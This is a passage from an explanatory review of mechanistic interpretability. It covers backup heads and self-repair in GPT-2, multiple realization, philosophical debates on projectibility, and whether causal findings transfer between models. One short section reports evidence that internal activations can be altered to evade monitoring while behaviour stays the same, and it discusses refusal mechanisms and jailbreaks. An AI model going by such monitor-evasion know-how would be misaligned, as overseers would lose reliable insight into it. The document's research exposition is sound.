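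To get these proportions from so many models, the researchers classified each one by how its accuracy fell with sequence length after 10,000 training steps, without tracing its circuit. They also note that each algorithm must produce the internal patterns they looked for, but that finding those patterns does not prove a model uses the algorithm. Still, the patching and probing results always agreed in the models they examined closely, and the two kinds of model could be told apart early in training. Models of the parity kind learned the parity for the full length of the sequence before the order, while the others learned both together.

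## Several mechanisms for one behaviour inside a single model

Li and colleagues trained models to combine permutations, and each model learned one of two algorithms. A single network can also contain more than one mechanism for the same behaviour. The simplest case is redundancy, in which one part can replace another, but this is multiple realization only if the two parts work differently.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

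The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how it completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification.

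Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this information to steer later heads away from "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. On average, the logit for the right name was 3.56 higher than the logit for the wrong one.

When the researchers ablated all three name movers, this margin fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to push the output towards "Mary", and the researchers named the eight with the largest effects "backup name movers". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and measured a drop in the margin from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups' direct contribution to the margin roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the team removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57,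 so the change in the backups caused part of the recovery.

Whether the backups amount to a second mechanism is less clear. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, so they are spares of the same kind. The others attend to different names, and two of them copy both names equally.

Some of the backups do not wait for a failure either. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that three of the four heads resembling name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are working. Another backup normally lowers the margin by 0.36 and raises it by 0.24 once the name movers are gone. (They replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt containing three different names, whereas Wang and colleagues used averages, so the two sets of results may not match exactly.)

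### How complete self-repair is

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for it in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport an athlete played, and disabled the attention heads one layer at a time.

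After some ablations, a later attention layer increased its contribution to the model's preferred answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower that answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it, although it could still contribute in GPT-2.

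Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from selected prompts to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. They measured repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit, excluding its influence on later components. If a head directly adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3.

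Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a head that supported the correct token even raised that token's logit. They also noticed, without testing it systematically, that previous-token and induction heads did not seem to be repaired. Self-repair is common, but a researcher can't assume that a particular head has a backup.

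### Repair without a second route

Part of the repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before a transformer computes its logits, it rescales the final residual stream to a standard size by dividing it by a number S. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains is amplified. Rushing and Nanda show that, if nothing else responds,

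change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough.

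Another cause is that some components counteract others. Suppose an early component adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this "anti-erasure" and found that small groups of neurons, which differed between prompts, were responsible for much of it.

The same thing happens in the indirect-object circuit, where two "negative" heads lower the logit of the correct name. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) attributed 39% of the circuit's self-repair to these two heads and found that the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

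Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that the apparent repair comes from opposition that was already there. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers changed these neurons' activations gradually, from their values on one statement to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how much each later component supported the original answer:

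E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when their signal is fully reversed. A component with a negative γ is a "counterweight". For example, if own is 0.5 and γ is −1, the component opposes the answer by 0.5 in the normal model and supports it by 0.5 when λ is 0. An experimenter who compared only these two states might think the component had changed its behaviour to compensate, although it followed the same rule in both.

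Ahmad and colleagues found a reliable straight-line relationship for 68 of the 81 later components they tested, and 52 of these were counterweights. A component that switched on only after a failure would instead produce a flat line followed by a rise, so the result is good evidence against a switch on this task. But the claim of a single explanation goes too far. The team tested only true-or-false questions in these four models, and in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, the rule left three of the ten heads they could test unexplained.

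Layers also oppose each other in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just added to the residual stream. The pattern appeared in five of seven model families and developed during training. It was absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the self-repair in that model.

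Some of the 70% recovery in Chinchilla came from MLPs that suppressed the answer less. Reduced suppression is not a second way of producing the answer, so the figure overstates how much of the behaviour had an alternative mechanism.

### When either route is enough

Now suppose that a network does have two complete routes, A and B, to the same answer. Each sends a signal of 4 to a later component, which can raise the answer's logit by at most 4:

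contribution to the logit = min(A + B, 4)

When both routes work, the total signal is 8 but the contribution is 4. Removing either A or B alone leaves the contribution at 4, while removing both reduces it to 0. A researcher who ablated one route at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

The same experiments give different results if the answer needs both routes, or if each route adds 2.

| How the routes combine | Both working | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
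|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Their effects add up | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, which interpretability researchers usually take for granted. On this theory, which David Lewis developed in 1973, one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other. But suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once, each hard enough to break it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The bottle would still have broken if either rock had been missing, so by this test neither rock broke it.

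Philosophers call it preemption when Suzy's rock hits the bottle first and Billy's would have hit it a moment later. Mueller puts backup heads in this category. Preemption is easier to investigate than overdetermination, because a researcher who has found the main component can remove it and see what takes over. When a behaviour is overdetermined, single ablations don't show the researcher which component to start with.

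Preemption can hide the main component as well. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by measuring their direct effects on the output, and might have overlooked them if they had only ablated heads and measured the total effect. For one name mover, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that inserting its normal output into a run on a corrupted prompt raised the margin by 2.58, but inserting its corrupted output into a normal run lowered the margin by only 0.29.

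Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. Components with similar roles usually add to one another's effects, so removing any one of them makes at least a small difference. But these small differences can greatly understate the components' combined importance. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) studied transformers trained on simple tasks such as sorting a sequence, and found that removing a group of early-layer components together did 14 times as much damage as the individual ablations predicted.

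### Joint interventions that reveal hidden routes

The obvious remedy is to remove several components together. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Testing all of these is manageable, but there are 2¹⁴⁴ groups if they can be any size, so researchers need a way to choose which ones to test.

One option is to combine the two kinds of patching described earlier. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats circuits as combinations of three logic gates, which correspond to the rows of the table. Noising (corrupting a component) can miss routes when each is enough alone, and denoising (restoring a component) can miss routes when both are needed. Both methods find routes whose effects add up. A connection that appears only under denoising therefore probably belongs to a set of alternatives. This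 comparison works only if the two methods are equally sensitive, since otherwise a connection whose effect is additive may appear under one method and not the other.

Researchers who already know one mechanism can look for its backups by removing it and retesting the other components. Gong and colleagues ranked each head by how much more its ablation mattered after they had removed the name movers. This takes only two ablations per head, one with the name movers present and one with them removed. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When the team instead removed three unrelated heads that caused similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, below chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, rather than on damage in general.

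The method was much less accurate in 12 other tests covering several types of head, where its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.12 with a separate measure of how much repair each head performed.

Mueller also suggests activating components that are normally inactive, to see whether they can produce the behaviour. This could reveal a dormant mechanism without first finding the active one, but researchers would still need to check whether those components ever produce the behaviour on real prompts.

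Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete by removing the same groups of heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit includes every route, each removal should affect both equally. But the largest difference they found between the two margins was 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. The circuit of 26 heads was therefore missing something important, even though it reproduced 87% of the model's normal performance.

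Removing more components can sometimes do less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the margin by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is working, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is gone. The damage measured in a joint ablation can therefore include harm caused by the remaining components as well as the loss of one route.

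### Routes that work together

Two mechanisms can also contribute to the same answer in normal operation. Mueller discusses a case that Marks and colleagues found in Pythia-70M, a small language model. When a prompt lists items numbered 1, 2 and 3, the model predicts 4 next. One mechanism promotes the next item in any numerical sequence. The other is a form of induction, which copies elements of earlier lists in the same text. An experimenter could separate them with a prompt that has no earlier list to copy.

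In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route estimates that the sum is around 92. Another computes the last digit, which must be 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. If the estimate is right to within five, the answer can only be 95. Neither route can give the exact answer alone, so the two are parts of one mechanism rather than two realizers. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

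Researchers have also proposed different mechanisms for addition in other models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each detect a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and raise the logits of answers that fit. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that models represent numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the Clock algorithm.

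Both teams studied GPT-J, so their disagreement does not show that different models add in different ways. The two accounts may be compatible. A neuron that responds to all answers ending in the same digit looks like a heuristic when viewed alone, but it could also be part of a Clock whose circle has ten positions. To show that GPT-J has two mechanisms for addition, researchers would have to disable one and find that the other still produced correct answers.

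### Routes that depend on the input

A model may also use different mechanisms for different prompts, as some models partly do when they learn a task from instructions instead of examples. Wang and colleagues tested this in GPT-2. The circuit finds the right name by excluding the one that appears twice, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name too: "John and Mary went to the store. Mary had a good day." GPT-2 then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors.

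The circuit correctly predicted that the model would do worse, but did not explain why the model still ranked the right name above the wrong one 77% of the time. Nainani and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* and found that GPT-2 reused all the components of the original circuit on altered prompts and added some connections between them. This looks more like one flexible mechanism than two separate ones, although the simple three-step description of the circuit no longer covers it.

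The difference is larger when the input changes from text to images. In *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), Nikankin, Arad and colleagues gave models equivalent tasks in text and images, such as counting the items in a written list or the objects in a picture. The two circuits for a task shared few components, but many components in one had similar functions to components in the other. The main differences were in how the models processed the list or picture itself.

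One model has two partly different realizers for correct counting if counting words in text and counting objects in a picture are treated as one behaviour. If they are treated as separate behaviours, each may have only one realizer. Treating them as one is reasonable here because the task and the correct answers are the same, but a researcher should still report the two kinds of input separately.

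### Does this flexibility limit causal explanation?

Some AI safety researchers conclude from self-repair that networks can carry out the same computation in many ways. They argue that this limits how far anyone can understand or control a network by breaking it into causal parts. They also cite evidence that people can alter a model's internal activations to evade monitoring without changing its behaviour.

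Self-repair supports this argument less than it first appears to. Some of the recovery comes from rescaling and counterweights, which are not alternative mechanisms. An ablation also leaves the other weights unchanged, so any backup must already have been in them. Researchers found the known backups with the same causal experiments that the argument calls into question, and Gong and colleagues' results show that researchers can improve such experiments once they know that backups exist.

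The argument is stronger if it is about how much computation a search requires. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that only a full search over combinations of components is guaranteed to account for every interaction, and that such a search is impossible for today's models. Partial searches can find some hidden routes but cannot prove that none remain.

How much these multiple mechanisms matter depends on what the explanation is for. To explain why GPT-2 answered "Mary" on a particular prompt, it may be enough to describe the active components and how they affected one another. To stop a model from ever producing a behaviour, an engineer has to disable every mechanism that can produce it, including those that were inactive in every experiment so far.

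## Why a causal finding may not carry over to another model or input set

Suppose an engineer ablates a few attention heads in a language model and an unwanted behaviour stops. The engineer would like to use the same fix on next year's model, or at least rely on it for untested prompts. Multiple realizability is a reason to hesitate, because a different mechanism may produce the same behaviour in the new model or on those prompts.

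1. An intervention shows that a set of components, S, produces behaviour B in model M on a set of inputs D.
2. B can have other realizers.
3. Seeing B in another model, or on other inputs, does not show which realizer is producing it.
4. So the finding about S carries over only with further evidence.

The two versions of the induction head fit this pattern, since ablating the previous-token head disrupts one but should not affect the other.

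A causal finding may not carry over to another model, but this doesn't mean that it is false there, or even probably false. Philosophers have debated the stronger claim that scientists cannot generalise at all about things that share a function but work differently inside.

### Jade and pain

A property is projectible if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. After seeing many green emeralds, for example, we can reasonably expect the next emerald to be green. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) argued that being jade is not projectible, because "jade" is a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, but then discover that every piece was jadeite. The observations support "jadeite is green" but are no evidence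 about nephrite, so "jade is green" has much less support than people thought.

Kim traces the problem to the word "or". Every green piece of jadeite is also an instance of "everything that is jadeite or nephrite is green". If such instances were enough to confirm that statement, they would also confirm "all nephrite is green", which follows from it, even if nobody had looked at any nephrite. Emeralds can also be split into two groups, African and non-African, but Kim considers this split harmless because emeralds from different places are similar in the way that prediction requires.

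Kim thinks pain is like jade. If sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, but pain has a very different physical basis in Martians, the human evidence gives us no reason to expect the same of Martians, because the regularity in humans depends on how human brains are wired. Kim adds that each instance of a mental state has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it, and that science sorts things into kinds by their causal powers. Pains with different realizers therefore belong to different scientific kinds, and psychology breaks up into a science of human minds, a science of reptile minds and so on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* describes this as reversing the original argument, since Putnam and Fodor had used multiple realizability to defend psychology's independence and Kim used it to deny that psychology is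 a single science.

Kim still allows laws about one "structure type", a group of systems that have the same physical basis for each mental state. A structure type could be smaller than a species, and a person might move from one type to another over time. Neuroscientists can study "the human brain" only because people happen not to differ very much. If they did, Kim says, each structure type might have too few members to be worth studying. Likewise, in the worst case for interpretability, every training run would produce its own mechanism, and an explanation of one network would apply only to that network.

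### Fodor's reply and later ones

In *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years* (1997), Fodor answered that pain differs from jade. Jade is just jadeite or nephrite, whereas a functional kind such as pain has no complete list of realizers, because something new could always play the same role. Fodor also thought that we have to find out empirically whether such a kind is projectible. Geologists' generalisations about mountains keep working, for example, even though mountains consist of many kinds of rock. Fodor could not explain why such different materials should produce the same large-scale regularities, but he did not think he had to. He compared the demand for an explanation to asking why there is anything except physics.

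The mountain example shows that Kim's conclusion doesn't follow from multiple realizability alone. But geologists' generalisations about mountains are trustworthy partly because geologists have studied mountains made of many kinds of rock. They would be less trustworthy if every mountain studied had been granite. Similarly, evidence from many similar neural networks supports a generalisation less well than evidence from networks that might plausibly differ.

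McClamrock also denies in *Emergence Unscathed* that multiple realizability disqualifies psychological kinds from science. Kim's principles are compatible with this, as the earlier wire example shows. Two wires with equal resistance can differ in some causal powers and share others, and an electrician's law may depend only on the shared ones.

Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, objects that Fodor wavers between two claims about psychology's independence from physics. The first is that psychology has laws of its own over and above those of physics. The second is that psychologists can't discover and use psychology's regularities by doing physics. Loewer thinks Fodor's arguments support only the second.

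Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, agrees with Kim that if psychological kinds are multiply realized functional kinds, then human, ape, Martian and robot psychology must be different sciences. Millikan's alternative is the "historical kind", whose members resemble one another because they were copied from the same originals or shaped by the same environment. Historical kinds may suit neural networks better than purely functional kinds. If two models learned from much the same text with much the same training method, their shared history is a much stronger reason to expect similar mechanisms than identical test scores would be.

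### Generalisations that survive a change of mechanism

A generalisation holds for every mechanism that produces a behaviour if it depends only on something all those mechanisms must do. For example, any model that continues "A B … A" with B must get information about the earlier B to the final position, so replacing that B with another token should change the prediction whichever heads the model uses. But the effect of ablating the previous-token head depends on the mechanism.

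*Autonomy generalised* points out that ecologists can ignore the Schrödinger equation, even though it presumably applies to migrating wildebeest, because they rely on regularities at the level of herds and habitats.

Training rewards correct outputs, so different mechanisms should give similar outputs on inputs like those in the training data, but their outputs may differ on other inputs. The two permutation algorithms that Li and colleagues studied were both almost perfect on inputs up to about the training length, but failed in different ways on longer ones.

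Safety engineers often want generalisations that depend on the mechanism, such as which component to disable or what a model will do on inputs unlike any in training.

### From "can have" to "often has"

To claim that an experiment has found the components responsible for a behaviour is already a strong claim, because another explanation may fit the same network and backup components may hide part of the mechanism. The inputs can also be too narrow. Geiger and colleagues ask what happens if a variable that researchers find in a network exists only on the inputs they used to find it.

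Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a case involving sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. Researchers used chat-formatted text to identify a feature associated with refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalise when they gave the same model ordinary web text.

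Lee and colleagues also imagine a model that translates English into Spanish and has a neuron that makes it choose the masculine "el". In the training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might detect doctors, which would make the model biased, or it might detect men. No experiment on sentences like the training data can distinguish the two, but testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor could.

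The mere possibility that a behaviour has other realizers is a weak reason to doubt that a causal finding carries over to another model, because an engineer could usually build another realizer by hand. Serious doubt requires showing that other realizers are common among the models to which someone wants to apply the finding. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that critics have questioned whether multiple realization is widespread in nature, and whether researchers have good reason to expect more cases.

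How often neural networks learn different mechanisms for the same behaviour depends on the task and the training setup. Gibson and colleagues' 64 small transformers split into two groups by seed alone, but the researchers had picked a borderline case, so the split doesn't show how often mechanisms differ in general. GPT-2 models learned the two permutation algorithms about equally often, which is better evidence that real differences can be common, at least on that task.

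The remaining premise, that a behaviour doesn't reveal which mechanism produces it, is true if two models match on every input in D. The models may still behave differently on inputs outside D, and researchers can also examine their internal mechanisms.

### Comparing two models without explaining either

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two models share a mechanism without having to describe the mechanism.

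1. Take the first model and alter components that play no part in the behaviour. This gives a variant with the same mechanism.
2. Check whether the first model's internal representations are closer to those of the variant or to those of the second model. Here, "close" means that a linear transformation can turn one set of representations into the other fairly accurately.
3. Repeat this with many variants, and do the same starting from the second model.

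If the models share a mechanism, the other model should be closer than the variant about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose mechanisms they had designed. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six mechanisms sorted the list and two counted. They made 100 versions of each, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of models with the same mechanism scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting mechanisms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the test also gave some idea of how different two mechanisms were.

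Sun and Toneva then tested language models on indirect object identification, the "Mary" and "John" task. Earlier researchers had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models scored higher than expected against GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why.

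This is promising, but researchers still have to do the causal work on a new model. To make the variants, Sun and Toneva had to know which components were outside the circuit, which they learned from the earlier studies of both families.

### How much one training run can tell us

Sometimes the only evidence available is that earlier runs agreed. A simple calculation shows how far that goes. Suppose a behaviour has exactly two possible mechanisms, X and Y, and let θ be the share of training runs that produce X. The researcher knows nothing about θ and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). The researcher also considers the runs exchangeable, which means that their order makes no difference to the probabilities. Then

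P(the first run uses X) = ∫₀¹ θ dθ = 1/2

P(the first two runs both use X) = ∫₀¹ θ² dθ = 1/3

If the first run uses X, the probability that the second does too is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. After n runs that all use X, the probability that the next one does is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Nine agreeing runs give 10/11, or about 91%.

The figure of 2/3 comes from the prior, under which any two runs have a 2/3 chance of matching before anyone has examined either. Examining the first run shows researchers which mechanism to look for in the second, but they have no evidence about how much mechanisms vary until they examine a second run too.

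A claim about many future models also needs more evidence than a claim about the next one. The chance that the next ten runs all use the same mechanism is 1/6 after one run and only 1/2 after nine agreeing runs.

The chance that the next training run will produce the same mechanism as earlier runs depends on the prior. Suppose there are three possible mechanisms and every mixture of them is equally likely. After one run, the chance that the next matches is 1/2, and after nine agreeing runs it is 5/6. If the researcher already knew that training always produced the same mechanism, one run would be enough to identify it.

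None of this applies to a new architecture. Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption for runs that differ only in their seeds, because the researcher has no reason to treat one run differently from another. A model with a different architecture comes from a different process, so it may produce X more or less often, or be unable to produce it at all. For example, models that keep positions out of the residual stream cannot use the position-based induction head.

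Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the new architecture has the same θ as the old one. Otherwise it has its own θ, about which the nine runs reveal nothing. The probability that the new model uses X is then

0.5 × 10/11 + 0.5 × 1/2 ≈ 0.70

More runs of the old architecture could never raise this probability above 0.75, but finding that a single run of the new one uses X would raise it to 0.83 for the next run. Examining even one model of the new type is therefore worthwhile. Saying in advance what should match also helps, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes several respects in which mechanisms in different models might correspond.

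### Three levels of causal claim

Researchers can also overstate what they have learned about the model they studied. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims into three levels, following a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They illustrate the levels with a model that refuses harmful requests.

- **Association:** certain activations go together with refusal.
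- **Intervention:** changing those activations changes how often the model refuses.
- **Counterfactual:** on one particular prompt, where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse.

Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, that doesn't show that the model uses those activations to refuse. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, they affect refusal on the prompts tested, but they may not be *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may not extend to new jailbreaks.

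Joshi and colleagues apply this to activation patching. Patching a set of components can show that changing them is sufficient to shift the output, on average over some prompts. It doesn't show that they are necessary, because another route might have produced the same output. In their scheme, necessity is a counterfactual claim about a particular prompt x₀:

output on x₀ with S ablated ≠ output on x₀

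Even if S is necessary in this sense, it may not be the only such set. Like Heimersheim and Nanda, Joshi and colleagues recommend running both denoising and noising experiments as a practical step towards testing necessity.

The line between the second and third levels is less sharp in a neural network than in medicine. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without the ablation and compare the outputs, whereas a doctor who gives a patient a drug cannot also see what would have happened to that patient without it. But deciding what to hold fixed is difficult. The output may survive the ablation if backup heads are free to respond, but may not if the researcher freezes them. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching gives a true counterfactual as an open problem.

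### Moving an effect to new conditions

Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of transportability, which specifies when a causal effect measured in one setting also applies in another. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should use this theory but mostly have not yet done so.

In the simplest case, the two settings differ only in how common certain types of input are. Then

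effect in the new setting = Σ_z (effect on inputs of type z) × (share of type z in the new setting)

Suppose ablating a head lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points on prompts that repeat a name and by 5 points on other prompts. If 90% of the test prompts repeat a name, the average drop is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 5 = 36.5 points. If only 20% of users' prompts repeat a name, the drop for users should be 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12 points. The original average doesn't carry over, but the researcher can calculate the new one without another experiment.

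This reweighting works only if the types capture every difference between the settings that changes the effect, the researcher has tested every type that occurs in the new setting, and the effect on each type is the same in both settings. The last condition is plausible when the model stays the same and only the mix of prompts changes. It is much less safe to assume for a different model, because the same type of prompt may trigger a different mechanism. Multiple realizability is therefore a bigger obstacle to applying a result to another model than to reweighting it for new prompts.

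Some researchers also want to draw conclusions about the world from a model's internals, for example by studying a network that predicts how proteins fold in order to learn how they fold. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends treating a mechanism found this way as a hypothesis to test, since the network may get the right answers through a process unlike the one that folds real proteins.

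### How researchers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They compared the level of evidence each method could provide with the level the wording implied. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used wording that could imply a higher level than the method supported. The gap was usually one level, as when researchers wrote about "the circuit" based on patching results. In 12.4% of the claims it was two levels, as when researchers trained a classifier on activations and concluded that the model "encodes" a concept.

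These figures are rough. The researchers did not sample the papers formally, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main scoring with human oversight. When seven language models rescored the claims, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. The models' agreement about the level of the wording was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the researchers' preset target of 0.6.

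The scoring rules were also strict. A claim that a model "may encode" something counted the same as a claim that it does. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting gaps that came only from conventional phrases, the figure fell to 47%.

The paper's scoring guide puts "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but its checklist for researchers puts "X encodes Y" at the level of association. Under the checklist, a classifier trained on activations would be enough to support the claim, and many of the two-level gaps would disappear.

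Joshi and colleagues say that they measured how readers might interpret the wording, not whether the findings were wrong. One of their examples of overstated wording came from a paper whose results several other groups had replicated. The study therefore supports the view that the field's vocabulary is loose, but not that half of the field's findings fail to generalise.

### Judging a method by its results

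In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed a more pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose measurable tasks that stand in for their real goals and judge a method by how well it does on them. On this view, if an intervention reliably makes a model safer, it matters little whether anyone has identified the true mechanism.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a substitute task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the model would pass the test but fail at the real goal. Suppose an intervention makes a model refuse 95% of the harmful requests in a test set. It may have made the model better at recognising harm, or sensitive to a few phrases common in the test. Either change would produce the 95% refusal rate, but only the first would help with requests worded differently. They point out that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features have failed when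 the data changed, and that some edits to a model's stored facts stop working when the user paraphrases the question.

A pragmatist can answer that the test set should have included different wordings. Joshi and colleagues accept that broad testing solves part of the problem. They argue that causal analysis also helps because it can identify in advance which changes are likely to cause failure, but they leave checking those predictions to future work. Their argument is strongest when testing is difficult, such as for rare or dangerous situations that engineers cannot reproduce beforehand.

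### Equal scores, different mechanisms

Developers often need to know whether two models with the same test score are equally reliable. Lee and colleagues argue that the score is not enough to tell, because one model may use a sound procedure while the other relies on shortcuts that fail when conditions change. They want researchers to evaluate the mechanisms as well as the outputs.

They say an interpretation is useful for this only if it is falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict failures nobody has seen yet. They rated four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and classifiers trained on activations, and judged that none currently meets all three standards. These ratings are their own assessment, not an experimental result.

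One of their examples is a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies or contradicts the second. Researchers found that models could often give the right answer after seeing only one of the sentences, because of accidental patterns in popular datasets. A high score therefore did not prove that a model had compared the sentences. But in 2022, Neha Srikanth and Rachel Rudinger found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily use these one-sentence shortcuts, even though the training data contained them.

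## How far separately trained networks converge on the same mechanism

Even when many mechanisms could produce a behaviour, training may only ever lead to one of them. It favours mechanisms whose parts are useful early in training and easy to reach from a random start, so two networks with the same architecture and training data may well learn the same mechanism even though their weights differ.

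Some apparent cases of divergence are also less clear than they first seemed. The two algorithms for modular addition turned out to be largely two stages of one computation. In the small transformers trained on Markov chains, the seed determined the mechanism near one threshold, but away from that threshold the number of training chains determined it. Multiple realization could therefore be easy in principle but uncommon in practice, and researchers have to compare many trained networks to find out.

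### The universality hypothesis

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image-recognition network on the same photographs, starting from different random weights. All four classified just under 59% of the test images correctly. They then paired each neuron in one network with the neuron in another whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations close to 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some features formed reliably while others were specific to one network. The average match was closest in the first layer and poorest in the fourth.

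A neuron in one network can lack a match in another even when both networks represent the same features. One network might use six neurons to capture how faces vary and another might use five, which leaves the sixth unmatched. Li and colleagues found that groups of neurons in different networks often covered the same range of variation, although the individual neurons divided it up differently.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea of universality from features to circuits, with the hypothesis that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The team had found two kinds of neurons in four different vision architectures. Curve detectors respond to a curved edge at a particular angle. "High-low frequency" detectors respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, and probably help to find the edge of an object against a blurred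 background.

Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. A neuron that detects fur and one that detects a dog's body would correlate strongly across ordinary photographs, although they detect different things. To show that circuits recur, researchers would need to find matching features in several successive layers and check that similar weights connect them. Researchers could compile a "periodic table" of visual features if universality held in its strongest sense, but if it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

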